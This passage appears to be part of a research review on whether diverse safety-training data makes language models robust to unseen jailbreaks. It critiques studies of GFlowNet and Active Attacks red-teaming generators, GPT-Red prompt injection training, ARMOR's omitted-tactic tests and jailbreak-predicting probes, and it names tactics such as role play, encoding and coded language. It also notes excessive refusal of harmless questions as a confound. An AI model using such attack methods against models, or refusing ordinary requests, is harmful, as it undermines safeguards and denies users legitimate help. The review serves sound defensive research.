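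Wu and colleagues also do not state which prompts they scored. The models trained on 3,000 prompts per dataset, but most of the datasets are larger. TRIDENT-CORE has 26,311 prompts averaging 58.5 tokens, and its type-token ratio is 0.18. If that ratio covered the whole dataset, the prompts would contain about 277,000 different words, which is implausible, compared with about 32,000 if it covered 3,000 prompts. So the wording scores probably come from samples, though not necessarily the samples used for training.

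The figures for WildBreak raise the same doubt. Its prompts have the most tactics but average 24 tokens, less than half the figure for any other dataset. A prompt that combines several tactics is usually much longer. The wording scores may come mostly from the dataset's plain requests, and the tactic scores from its jailbreaks.

Overlap between training and test data matters less. Four of the six datasets supplied the prompts for Basebench, so four models were tested on prompts from the same source as their training data. Leaving Basebench out doesn't change the order of the six datasets by average ASR, and neither does keeping only the four benchmarks that contain jailbreaks (XSTest, AdvBench, StrongREJECT and Edgebench), so the coefficients in the first two columns stay the same. But none of the four strictly tests unseen attacks for every dataset. For example, WildBreak's tactics include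 role play, which is close to the persona modulation added to AdvBench.

The correlations exclude TRIDENT, although it produced the lowest ASRs. Its scores for wording, inertia and intent are for TRIDENT-CORE, but the model was trained on TRIDENT-EDGE. Including it would change the coefficient for intent entropy from −0.37 to 0.14, so six or seven datasets are too few to support firm conclusions.

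### One training run per dataset

Wu and colleagues report a single result for each dataset, as they do in their ablations. The average attack success rates for AART and ATTAQ differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so another run with the same data could easily reverse their order.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much models vary when their safety data is the same. They started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 corpora. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the training examples, and then sampled 20 responses from each of the 150 resulting models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

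The order of the examples accounted for 19% of the variance in how often jailbreaks succeeded (95% interval 11% to 37%). The pretraining corpus accounted for 49% and the pretraining run for 32%. All 150 models were trained on the same safety data, so its diversity explains none of this variation. The percentages are shares of the variance among these models, so they can't be used as a margin of error for Llama 3.1 8B, and larger models may vary less. Still, they are a good reason to train several models per dataset before ranking the datasets.

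Chang and colleagues also compared which prompts broke each model. Two models from the same pretraining run broke on nearly the same prompts (a correlation of 0.984), while two from different runs on the same corpus had less overlap (0.811). A safety dataset that covers one model's weak points well may therefore cover another's less well, even if the two models have the same design and were pretrained on the same text.

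In *TRIDENT*, training on WildBreak lowered ASR on AdvBench from 0.44 to 0.14 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.71 to 0.35 for Mistral 7B, but only from 0.75 to 0.71 for Gemma 7B. WildBreak's diversity scores were the same in all three cases. These scores might still rank datasets correctly for each model, but Wu and colleagues tested the other five datasets only on Llama.

### Data that weakens safety training

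Two 2025 studies relate features of a dataset to a model's later vulnerability, but they examine vulnerability caused by fine-tuning, not robustness to unseen attacks. After a developer trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests, someone else may fine-tune it for another purpose, which can weaken the refusals. The studies examine which fine-tuning data weakens refusals most, or which safety training best survives fine-tuning. Jailbreak training sets are meant to add robustness, so a feature that predicts damage from fine-tuning may not predict protection against attacks.

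In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), Pandey, Simko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six datasets. One was a general set of instructions, three covered engineering, law and cybersecurity, and two paired harmful questions with harmful answers. They attacked each model with GCG and two similar search methods, AutoPrompt and PEZ. The average attack success rate rose from 18.8% for the original model to between 20.0% and 21.7% after training on the four ordinary datasets, and to 42.5% and 61.7% after training on the two harmful ones.

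Across the datasets, ASR had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the type-token ratio of the prompts and −0.71 with that of the responses. Taken at face value, this means that varied wording in prompts makes a model more vulnerable, while varied wording in responses makes it less so. Pandey and colleagues therefore suggest that lexical diversity in responses may improve robustness.

The evidence for this is weak. The reported p-values, 0.007 for prompts and 0.0009 for responses, match a calculation with 18 data points, presumably one for each pairing of the six datasets and three attacks. But each dataset has only one type-token ratio, and the results of the three attacks on a model are not independent. With six data points, coefficients of this size would have p-values of roughly 0.2 and 0.1.

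Nearly all the variation in ASR is also between the two harmful datasets and the four ordinary ones. The rates are multiples of 1/80, so each attack apparently used 80 prompts, which would make the gap between the best and worst ordinary datasets four successes out of 240. Any feature that happens to separate the two groups will correlate with ASR, and toxicity, response length and prompt sentiment all have coefficients about as large as those for wording.

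Text length probably explains the wording results. Pandey and colleagues averaged the ratio over individual texts, which favors short ones. Prompts in the two harmful datasets average 15 and 17 tokens, and both sets have a ratio of 0.97, while legal prompts average 41 tokens and have a ratio of 0.86. Among responses, the harmful ones are longer and have lower ratios. They average 123 and 374 tokens, with ratios of 0.67 and 0.64, while legal answers average 46 tokens, with a ratio of 0.88.

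The paper also reports each dataset's vocabulary size and total tokens, and dividing the first by the second gives a pooled ratio. This ratio ranges from 0.02 for the general instructions, the largest dataset, to 0.11 for engineering, and its rank correlation with average ASR is −0.41. It depends mostly on dataset size, so it is no better as a measure of diversity, but it shows that the sign of the correlation can change with how the ratio is computed.

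In addition to correlations, Pandey and colleagues ran a causal mediation analysis, which tries to split a feature's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through changes in the model's internal activations. For prompt type-token ratio, the total effect was significant (p = 0.047), but neither part was. The total effects of all six features they tested had p-values between 0.039 and 0.047. Such similar values would be expected if all six features reflected the same split between harmful and ordinary data.

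*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger design, because the researchers chose the safety data themselves. They took 7,774 harmful prompts with responses from Llama 2 7B Chat and used a model's internal representations to measure how similar each example was to the data for a later fine-tuning task, such as summarizing chats. They then picked the most similar examples, the least similar ones or a random selection. They trained Llama 2 base models on one of these subsets along with general instruction data, fine-tuned them on the task and measured how often they gave harmful answers. The table shows the percentages of harmful answers for subsets of 5,000 examples.

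| Model and later task | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before the later task | 7.00 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 7B, general instructions | 44.67 | 41.33 | 39.67 |
| 7B, chat summaries | 39.00 | 36.67 | 35.67 |
| 7B, 100 harmful examples | 67.00 | 66.67 | 69.67 |
| 13B, before the later task | 16.67 | 11.33 | 10.33 |
| 13B, chat summaries | 80.33 | 76.33 | 70.00 |

In most cases, safety training held up worst when its data resembled the later task, by up to 10.33 points. Hsiung and colleagues call this pattern consistent, but the least similar subset did worst when the later task consisted of 100 harmful examples. The amount of safety data had a larger effect. Before any later task, the 7B model gave harmful answers 63% of the time with no safety data, about 22% with 1,000 examples and about 7% with 5,000.

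The 7B models trained on the three subsets were almost equally safe before the later fine-tuning, so similarity to the task predicted how well the protection lasted, not how strong it was at the start. Similarity is based on the distance between two datasets, whereas a diversity score describes one. A company that offers fine-tuning can compute this distance because it has both datasets, but a developer preparing for new jailbreaks doesn't have the second one.

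## Training on one generator's attacks and testing on another's

In cross-attack tests, a model is trained on one generator's prompts and attacked with another's. Most of the evidence from these tests comes from work on GFlowNets, which are attack models trained to produce prompts that are varied as well as successful. The table below gives invented attack success rates (ASRs). Generator A writes only role-play prompts, while generator B writes both role-play prompts and encoded requests.

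| Model trained on | Attacked by A | Attacked by B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 80% | 80% |
| A's prompts | 2% | 40% |
| B's prompts | 4% | 3% |

The 2% and 3% are same-generator results. In the cross-attacks, B's prompts succeed 40% of the time against the model trained on A, while A's prompts succeed 4% of the time against the model trained on B. This gap suggests that B's prompts cover what A's do but not the reverse. The top row matters because a drop to 4% would mean little if A's prompts had succeeded only 5% of the time against the original model.

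### Sampling prompts in proportion to reward

An attacker trained only to maximize its reward ends up repeating its best prompt. A GFlowNet (generative flow network) instead learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, applied this to red-teaming. (They are a different team from the one behind *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*) Their reward for a prompt x is

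$$R(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\log p(\text{toxic} \mid x, y)\right]\right) \times p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

Here y is the target model's answer, a classifier estimates the probability that y is toxic, and p_ref is the probability that an ordinary language model would write the prompt. With β = 0.1 and γ = 1, the first factor is roughly the toxicity score to the tenth power. If three prompts score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 and are equally likely under the reference model, the ideal GFlowNet writes them 53%, 30% and 16% of the time.

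Training minimizes a squared error for each prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \left(\log Z + \log p_\theta(x) - \log R(x)\right)^2$$

In this formula, p_θ(x) is the attacker's probability of writing prompt x, and Z is a learned number that should end up equal to the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. The error is zero when p_θ(x) = R(x)/Z. If the attacker writes a prompt more often than that, training lowers its probability even if the prompt works well. The attacker can also learn from stored prompts it wrote much earlier, which helps it keep attacks it would otherwise forget.

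But the reward is hard to balance. Lee and colleagues list two prompts with almost equal toxicity scores whose log-probabilities under the reference model are about −83 and −26. An ideal GFlowNet would generate the second more than 10²⁴ times as often, mostly because it is shorter and more ordinary. They therefore added a second stage, in which they kept every stored prompt that passed toxicity and fluency thresholds and trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate all of them equally. This stage took about two hours, compared with almost 42 for the first.

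### The 2024 safety-tuning result

Lee and colleagues then trained six copies of Gemma 2B, a small chat model, each on 1,024 prompts from a different attacker. They paired the prompts with refusals that Gemma wrote when told to refuse, then tested each model on prompts from all six attackers. The model trained on prompts from the two-stage GFlowNet best resisted the other attackers trained by reinforcement learning. None of the other five models could defend against the two-stage GFlowNet. The results appear only in a chart, and the attacker was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

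Lee and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the training prompts matters for safety training. But the six sets also differed enormously in how often their prompts worked. Against Gemma 2B before safety training, the success rates were:

- 85% for the two-stage GFlowNet
- 12% for the GFlowNet without its second stage
- 98% for REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, whose prompts were almost identical
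- 0% for an attacker trained with the novelty reward of Hong and colleagues
- 18% for prompting with examples
- 4% for an attacker that had only imitated existing harmful prompts

The model trained on the novelty attacker's prompts was therefore learning to refuse prompts it already refused. Only one of the six sets was both varied and successful, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of variety from the effect of attack success.

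A second result shows the problem more clearly. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the novelty attacker's prompts had a higher mean cosine distance than the two-stage GFlowNet's (0.85 versus 0.68), but none of them succeeded, compared with 63% of the GFlowNet's.

### Retraining the victim while the attacker learns

GFlowNets can still settle on whatever is easiest to find. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, show six sample prompts from a GFlowNet attacker, and all six ask how to find out where somebody is or lives. Their remedy is to change the victim, the model under attack, so that prompts which used to work stop earning a reward. Training lasts 5,000 steps, and every 1,000 steps the method does the following:

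1. Collect all the prompts that have succeeded so far.
2. Have the victim write refusals to them, and fine-tune it on the pairs.
3. Reset the attacker to its starting weights and empty its store of prompts.

The new attacker then has to find prompts that still work on the retrained victim. A final attacker learns to imitate the prompts from all the rounds. The periodic retraining added 78 minutes to a run of about 22 and a half hours. Prompt diversity rose over the first five rounds and then leveled off.

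Yun and colleagues tested this on four chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and repeated every experiment three times. The next table gives defense rates averaged over the four models. The "novelty reward" attacker uses only embedding similarity, without the self-BLEU part. The last column is the paper's headline average.

| Model trained on prompts from | Attacked by REINFORCE | Attacked by novelty reward | Attacked by GFlowNet | Attacked by Active Attacks | Reported average |
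|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 7.9 | 18.5 | 3.5 | 11.3 | 39.6 |
| REINFORCE | 100.0 | 83.0 | 62.9 | 45.0 | 81.5 |
| Novelty reward | 86.6 | 100.0 | 60.8 | 51.5 | 82.9 |
| GFlowNet | 93.4 | 83.6 | 97.9 | 71.9 | 91.0 |
| Active Attacks | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

The reported averages overstate every method's robustness. Each covers six attackers, including the one that supplied the training prompts. Two others, not shown in the table, work from examples and imitate existing prompts, respectively. The victim models already blocked about 98% of these two attackers' attempts before any extra training, so a model with no extra training averages 39.6% although it blocks only about 10% of the attacks in the table.

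Leaving out those two attackers and each model's own attacker lowers the averages to 63.6% for REINFORCE, 66.3% for the novelty reward and 82.9% for the GFlowNet, while Active Attacks stays at 99.7%. The order is the same, but each average now covers a slightly different set of attackers. The other three models can be compared on the same Active Attacks prompts, of which they blocked 45.0%, 51.5% and 71.9%, respectively.

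The novelty reward beat REINFORCE by 1.4 points in the reported averages, with a spread between runs of about 3 points for each. On Llama 3.2 3B, the novelty-trained model did worse than the REINFORCE-trained one, 80.9% against 85.7%. The novelty attacker also seems to have sometimes failed altogether. Before extra training, Gemma 3 4B blocked 33.3% of the attacker's prompts on average, with a spread of 47.1 points across three runs. This is only possible if it blocked almost nothing in two runs and almost everything in the third.

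*Active Attacks* reports in its abstract a relative gain of more than 400 times over GFlowNets. This figure is the ratio of two success rates on Qwen: 31.28% for Active Attacks against the GFlowNet-trained model, and 0.07% for the GFlowNet against the model trained on Active Attacks. With 1,024 prompts in each of three runs, 0.07% is two successful prompts. Averaged over the four victims, the rates are 28.1% and 0.24%, a ratio of about 117. Active Attacks does transfer much better than the GFlowNet, but the size of the ratio depends on a handful of successes.

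### The same prompts used to train other models

Yun and colleagues also trained nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on the prompts found by attacking the smallest victim, Qwen2.5 1.5B. Averaging the published defense rates over these nine models gives different results for the middle-ranked methods.

| Training prompts from | Qwen2.5 1.5B, the original victim | Average of nine other models |
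|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 49.2 | 75.3 |
| Imitating existing prompts | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| REINFORCE | 87.7 | 72.7 |
| Novelty reward | 88.5 | 74.4 |
| GFlowNet | 89.3 | 76.6 |
| Active Attacks | 99.3 | 98.6 |

On the nine other models, the first five sets were within 4 points of one another, and the spread between runs on one model often exceeded 10 points. The GFlowNet's prompts did worse than an untrained attacker's prompts on five of the nine. The paper gives no defense rates for these models before the extra training, so the first five sets may have helped very little. Only Active Attacks kept its advantage on these models, and that advantage was large on every model except Llama 3.1 8B, where the GFlowNet set did equally well.

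### Defense rates beside the diversity scores

Yun and colleagues measure diversity in two ways. One is the usual mean cosine distance between embeddings, which they found could be high even when nearly all the prompts fell into one category of harm. They therefore propose a categorical distance. A classifier assigns each prompt to one of 11 categories of harm or to a twelfth, "non-toxic", and the score is the mean cosine distance between vectors that each have a 1 in the prompt's category and 0 elsewhere. Two such vectors are at distance 0 if the categories match and 1 if they don't, so for a large set the score is simply

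$$1 - \sum_{k} p_k^2,$$

the chance that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories. A set spread evenly over five categories scores 0.80, and one split 80, 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores 0.35.

Active Attacks ranks first both by this measure and on defense rate. Its sample prompts against Qwen fall into 6 of the 11 categories, while the samples from each of the other three attackers fall into one. REINFORCE, whose attacks are the most repetitive, has the lowest defense rate of the four. Diversity matches defense rate less closely for the two attackers in between. Yun and colleagues describe both the novelty attacker and the GFlowNet as varied in embeddings but narrow in categories, yet their defense rates differ by 8 points. The scores for the main comparison appear only as points in a chart, so readers can't compute an exact rank correlation.

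The match also depends on leaving out the two attackers that rarely succeed. Lee and colleagues found that these attackers produce diverse but ineffective prompts. In *Active Attacks*, models trained on the two attackers' prompts had the lowest average defense rates, 52.3% and 55.8%. If the prompts were as varied there as in the earlier study, the two worst training sets would score high on embedding spread.

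A separate comparison uses a different harmfulness classifier and gives actual figures for cosine distance, 0.53 for Active Attacks and 0.47 for the GFlowNet. The spread for Active Attacks is 0.06, so the difference could be noise. (The success rate for Active Attacks in this comparison, 87.35%, is identical to the one in another table with the original classifier, so one of them may be a copying error.)

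Categorical distance also measures topics, not tactics. And because "non-toxic" counts as a category, mixing harmless prompts into a narrow set raises the score.

### Stable-GFlowNet

The learned number Z is a weak point of GFlowNets, because the attacker has to estimate a sum over every possible prompt from a tiny sample. Kwon and colleagues avoid it by comparing prompts in pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1, x_2) = \left(\log \frac{p_\theta(x_1)}{p_\theta(x_2)} - \log \frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2$$

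If one prompt earns twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often, and the normalizing constant Z cancels out of this ratio. Stable-GFlowNet also ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference is probably noise in the victim's answers or the classifier's scores.

An ablation suggests why Stable-GFlowNet found 134 unique attacks when a standard GFlowNet found about 18. The standard GFlowNet found 14 with the usual penalty for unlikely text, and 67 when a filter on each prompt's least likely tokens replaced that penalty. Adding the pairwise loss raised the count to 108, and ignoring near-equal pairs raised it to 121. The largest proportional gain therefore came from relaxing the limits on what the attacker could write. Two simpler ways of avoiding Z, based on the mean and the median of a batch, did about as well as the pairwise loss (106 and 110).

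For the cross-attack test, Kwon and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B, each on successful prompts from one of four attackers together with two standard collections of harmful requests. The standard GFlowNet succeeded 0.03% of the time against the model trained on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 22.5% of the time against the model trained on the standard GFlowNet's prompts, 56.3% against the one trained on Jailbreak-R1's, and 83.2% against the one trained on Rainbow Teaming's.

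The next table lists these results with the diversity scores already given for the four attackers. The last column, calculated for this report, is the average ASR of the other three attackers against each trained model.

| Training prompts from | Successful prompts | Unique attacks | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | ASR of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-GFlowNet | 976 | 134 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.3% |
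| Standard GFlowNet | 962 | 18 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 8.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 79 | 75 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 25.5% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 38 | 33 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 50.7% |

The standard GFlowNet's set is the least diverse by every measure in the table, but it produced the second most robust model. The rank correlation between diversity and robustness is −0.6 for embedding diversity and for self-BLEU, and 0.4 for the number of unique attacks. The number of successful prompts, which comes from a separate run, has a perfect rank correlation with robustness. That correlation falls to 0.6 with the success rates from the main experiment, where Rainbow Teaming has the doubtful 66%. Four sets are far too few to establish any of this, but the negative correlation for embedding diversity is the opposite of what a developer choosing by embedding spread would expect.

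Kwon and colleagues complicated the comparison by copying prompts from attackers with few successes until each set had about 900. Jailbreak-R1 had about 75 successes, so each would have needed about 12 copies. Self-BLEU on the set used for training would then be 1, the worst possible value, instead of 0.07. The two sets that look most varied in the table were therefore small collections repeated many times in training, and their poor results may reflect a shortage of distinct examples.

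### What the attackers have in common

The test attacks in these studies are less new than the term "cross-attack" suggests. All the trained attackers in *Active Attacks* start from Qwen2.5 1.5B, and the standard recipe first fine-tunes it on the same two collections of harmful prompts. The same classifier, Llama Guard 2, supplies the reward, decides which prompts succeeded and scores the trained models. Attackers get no reward for attacks that the classifier fails to recognize as harmful, so those attacks appear in neither the training data nor the test. Kwon and colleagues partly checked for this by judging attacks with a second classifier, and the two GFlowNets kept success rates above 90%. They did not run this check on the safety-trained models.

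Active Attacks and the GFlowNet are especially similar, because they use the same method to attack the same model for the same reward until Active Attacks first retrains the victim at step 1,000. The Active Attacks training set therefore probably contains much of what a plain GFlowNet finds, plus attacks from later rounds. A model trained on that set would be expected to block most of the GFlowNet's attacks, so the 99.8% it blocks isn't evidence that it resists unfamiliar kinds of attack.

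Most of the prompts are also not jailbreaks in the sense used here. In *Active Attacks* a prompt can have at most 20 tokens, which leaves little room for role play and even less for combining tactics. The samples are mostly direct questions or commands, and some aren't harmful at all. One is "What is the treatment of choice for tetanus patients?", and the classifier flagged the exchange as specialized advice. The victim's answers are limited to 30 tokens, so the classifier scores only the first sentence or two.

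Jailbreak-R1 is the main exception, because it wraps requests in elaborate scenarios and fictional purposes. In the tests by Kwon and colleagues, 7.4% of its prompts succeeded before safety training, and 0.55% succeeded against the model trained on Stable-GFlowNet's mostly plain prompts. This drop, from about 75 successes to about 6, is the best evidence in these papers that protection can carry over to tactics outside the training set, although Jailbreak-R1 was already weak against this model before the training.

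Excessive refusal could produce the same numbers. After training on Active Attacks prompts, Llama 3.2 3B blocked 100.00% of the prompts from all six attackers in all three runs. Yun and colleagues found little change on six general tests, including school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Kwon and colleagues found that accuracy on a broad knowledge test stayed at about 60%, which they take as a sign that the model does not refuse indiscriminately. Such tests contain few questions that look like attacks, so OR-Bench, the set of harmless requests that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used, would have been a better check.

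### GPT-Red and attacks that fit one defender

The largest published effort of this kind comes from OpenAI. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that started from GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent models. It trains mainly on prompt injection, which means planting instructions in an email, web page or file so that a model reading it acts against its user, but it also practices jailbreaks. The attacker trains at the same time as several defending models and can try draft attacks on a defender before submitting one.

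The attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks when trained against a single defender, and Wallace and colleagues report that adding defenders counteracted this. In one demonstration, they trained the attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights, then replayed the attacks found for each defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which Wallace and colleagues interpret as a sign that the attacker had learned varied strategies suited to each model's weaknesses.

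Lee and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar observation. REINFORCE's near-identical prompts succeeded 98% of the time on Gemma 2B, 91% of the time on Mistral 7B and never on nine other models, which they present as a drawback of attackers that lack diversity. The two-stage GFlowNet's prompts succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time on the same ten models. Both readings are reasonable, because prompts can fail to transfer when they share one trick that fits one model or when they use many tricks fitted to many models. Transfer between models therefore can't serve as a diversity score by itself. Because success varies by model, a count of unique successful attacks also depends on both the set of prompts and the victim model, and it can change when the developer trains a different model.

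Wallace and colleagues assessed the diversity of GPT-Red's attacks by "qualitative inspection" rather than a numerical measure, but they did run held-out tests. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld one dataset from each kind of task, such as web search, and all coding-agent tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89% in one. It also blocked every human-written attack from a public 2025 prompt-injection contest, except one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success.

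The contest result is a full cross-attack test, since people wrote the attacks and a model supplied the adversarial training. But the contest predates GPT-5.6, whose training also included much besides GPT-Red's prompts. In controlled runs on smaller models, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust to held-out prompt injections than those trained against a fixed one. As with Active Attacks, the learning attacker supplied stronger prompts as well as a changing variety of them. No experiment in these four papers changes the diversity of the training prompts while holding their success rate constant.

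## Removing whole attack families from training

The generators in a cross-attack test may share tactics, so the test may not show how well a model resists a tactic missing from its training. In an omitted-family test, the researcher measures this directly by leaving one tactic out of training and then attacking the model with it.

### What the design measures

The full design omits each family in turn. With ten families, the researcher trains ten models on nine families each and attacks each model with the family left out of its training. The researcher also tests the original model and a model trained on all ten families. Suppose encoded requests succeed 60% of the time against the original model, 25% against the model trained without them and 2% against the model trained on all ten families. The other nine families then provided 35 percentage points of protection, and the remaining 23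 points required training on encoded requests.

Removing a whole attack family is a stricter test than the others because the tactic itself is missing from training, but this depends on the researcher labelling the attacks correctly. An unlabelled role-play prompt left in the training set still teaches the model about role play. The Egida experiments included one split of this kind, with nine styles held out together.

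Removing whole families from training is a better way to test measures of distance than measures of diversity. Suppose a collection has five families of equal size, at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line, and the researcher omits each in turn.

| Omitted family | Tactic entropy of the other four | Mean pairwise distance between the other four | Distance from the omitted family to the nearest of the others |
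|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 5.17 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 5.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 5.17 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 7 |

Tactic entropy is the same in every row because four equally common families always remain, so it can't show which omission will reduce robustness most. Mean pairwise distance does identify the family at 10, since removing it leaves the narrowest set, but the researcher can compute this only because the omitted family is already known. Before a new attack appears, the developer has one training set, and its spread (4.40 for all five families) is the same whatever the attack turns out to be. A diversity score could at best predict the average result over many new attacks.

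### Three tactics removed from ARMOR's training

In *ARMOR*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B to reason in three steps before it answers. The model picks the tactic that best matches the prompt, states the request that the tactic hides, and checks that request against a written safety policy. Its instructions list 29 tactics to choose from, most of them forms of persuasion or disguise. The training data included 15,000 harmful examples. Some were plain requests that a language model had rewritten using a randomly chosen tactic, and others were published jailbreaks that OpenAI's o3-mini had labelled with a tactic.

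For the omission test, Zhao and colleagues retrained the model without the training data for three tactics: coded language (hinting at the harmful thing without naming it), role play, and format changes such as putting the request in JSON. These made up 20.7% of the training examples that used a tactic, about twice the share they would have if all 29 tactics were equally common. For each omitted tactic, the table gives the percentage of new prompts that got harmful answers. STAR-1 and STAIR are other published models that reason about safety before answering.

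| Tactic | Original Qwen2.5 7B | STAR-1 | STAIR | ARMOR, trained on the tactic | ARMOR, tactic omitted | ARMOR, tactic omitted but added to the list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded language | 38 | 8 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Role play | 29 | 9 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Format changes | 44 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Training without the three tactics still removed about nine tenths of the original model's harmful answers. This is a much better result for unseen tactics than the persona modulation test in *TRIDENT*, where training on past-tense prompts alone gave no protection. Leaving the tactics out raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2 to 4 points. All the figures are whole percentages, which would fit about 100 prompts per tactic, and in that case the difference is two to four prompts.

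The omission was probably incomplete, because the training data still included close relatives of all three tactics. Some prompts told the model to act as an unrestricted AI, which is hard to distinguish from role play. Others softened the description of a harmful act, which is close to coded language, or buried a request inside a coding tutorial, which is close to a format change. Zhao and colleagues also gave each prompt a single label. Half of the pool of published jailbreaks came from WildJailbreak, whose prompts combine several tactics, so a prompt with a different label could easily have contained role play.

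The comparison with STAR-1 and STAIR is weak evidence about ARMOR's method. Zhao and colleagues tested the published models without retraining them on ARMOR's data. STAIR also started from an older version of Qwen, and STAR-1's safety data has only about 1,000 examples. ARMOR may have done better simply because it trained on more jailbreaks of more kinds.

### How much comes from reading the intent

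Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to intent extraction. In their view, every jailbreak hides a harmful request, so a model that has learned to recover the request can do so even when it is hidden in an unfamiliar way. If they are right, variety of tactics matters because it teaches this general skill, and the number of tactics would predict robustness only until the model has learned it.

They tested parts of this explanation. When ARMOR identified the hidden request correctly, it gave no harmful answers. A version trained without the tactic-matching step, but still required to state the intent, gave harmful answers to 5.2% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 0.3% for the full model and 78.4% for the original Qwen. On PAIR prompts it gave harmful answers to 13.1%, hardly better than the original's 15.6%. Stating the intent therefore seems to have been enough against the WildJailbreak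 prompts but not the PAIR prompts. Both sources also supplied training data, so neither result shows how well the model resists unseen tactics.

Some of the protection comes from the instructions rather than training. Giving the original Qwen the tactic list and the safety policy, with no extra training, cut its harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 78.4% to 43.4%. Removing both from the trained ARMOR raised its rate from 0.3% to 26.3%. There is no comparison with a model trained on the same 15,000 prompts with plain refusals and no reasoning steps, so it is unclear how much of the result for omitted tactics comes from intent extraction and how much from ordinary safety training on a varied set.

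ARMOR also refuses more harmless questions than the original Qwen. It answered 86% of the XSTest questions that are harmless but resemble harmful ones, while Qwen answered 96.8%. STAR-1 and STAIR answered even fewer than ARMOR. Zhao and colleagues did not report XSTest results for the model with three tactics omitted.

According to its abstract, ARMOR reduces the success of unseen jailbreak strategies to zero. That figure comes from another test, on four published attacks that were not on the original list, after descriptions of those attacks were added to it. A developer can add such descriptions only once an attack is known. With the original list, the highest success rate was 1.0%, which is still very low.

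Zhao and colleagues computed no diversity or distance measure for any of these tests. In the omission test, a diversity score would have been of little use, because there was one reduced training set and so one score for all three tactics. The results were also too close together to rank. The four published attacks differ more when the model has no list at all, and here a guess based on similar tactics would have gone wrong. Disguising the request as a coding task succeeded 20.1% of the time, although the training data contained tactics much like it. Flipping the order of words or letters has no obvious relative among the 29 tactics, yet it succeeded only 1.7% of the time. (Zhao and colleagues give no rates for the original model on these four attacks, so flipping may have been weak from the start.)

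### Predicting which prompts will succeed

A leave-one-out test needs many training runs, but a researcher can run a cheaper version on a model's activations. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and recorded which prompts succeeded against five open-weight models. They then trained probes to predict success. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as its input. The simplest one here computes

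$$\hat{y} = \text{sigmoid}(w^\top x + w_0),$$

where x is the model's activation vector at the last token of the prompt, and w and w₀ are numbers learned from examples. The output is an estimate of the probability that the jailbreak will work, made before the model has written a word of its answer. Kirch and colleagues also tried two kinds of probe that can learn more complicated patterns.

When the training and test prompts came from the same attack methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two. Guessing would give 50%, because half of the prompts in each dataset had succeeded. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and trained ten probes, each on nine of the attacks, to predict success on the one left out. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was usually below 70%. Individual probes often did worse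 than guessing, and only a few scored above 80%. All three kinds of probe did consistently better on Ministral 8B, which Kirch and colleagues describe as a model without safety fine-tuning.

The probes' failure is indirect evidence about safety training, because a probe observes the model without changing it. If every jailbreak worked by producing the same change inside the model, a probe that learned to detect that change from nine attacks would also detect it in the tenth. The probes mostly failed to do this, so the attacks seem to work in different ways, and training that corrects the model's reaction to nine of them may not protect against the tenth. But fine-tuning can alter the activations themselves, and it might make a new attack easier to recognize even though no probe could recognize it before. Kirch and colleagues did fine-tune the models on their jailbreak data, but they tested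 the results on plain harmful requests, not on omitted attacks.

A probe might also fail because of limited data. On Llama 3.2 3B, the most successful attack worked only 14% of the time, so no attack could supply more than 42 successful prompts out of 300. A balanced test with 84 prompts has a standard error of about 5 points, so some useless probes would score well below 50% by chance. The median attack success rate was 26% on Ministral and 2% to 10% on the other models, so Ministral's probes may have transferred better because they had more successes to learn from. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed a universal feature.

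Their finding can be true alongside that of Ball and colleagues, who found shared representations across jailbreak types and showed that subtracting one jailbreak's vector stopped jailbreaks of other types. Pushing the activations hard in one direction may stop many kinds of attack, even if a prompt's position along that direction is a poor predictor of whether it would have succeeded.

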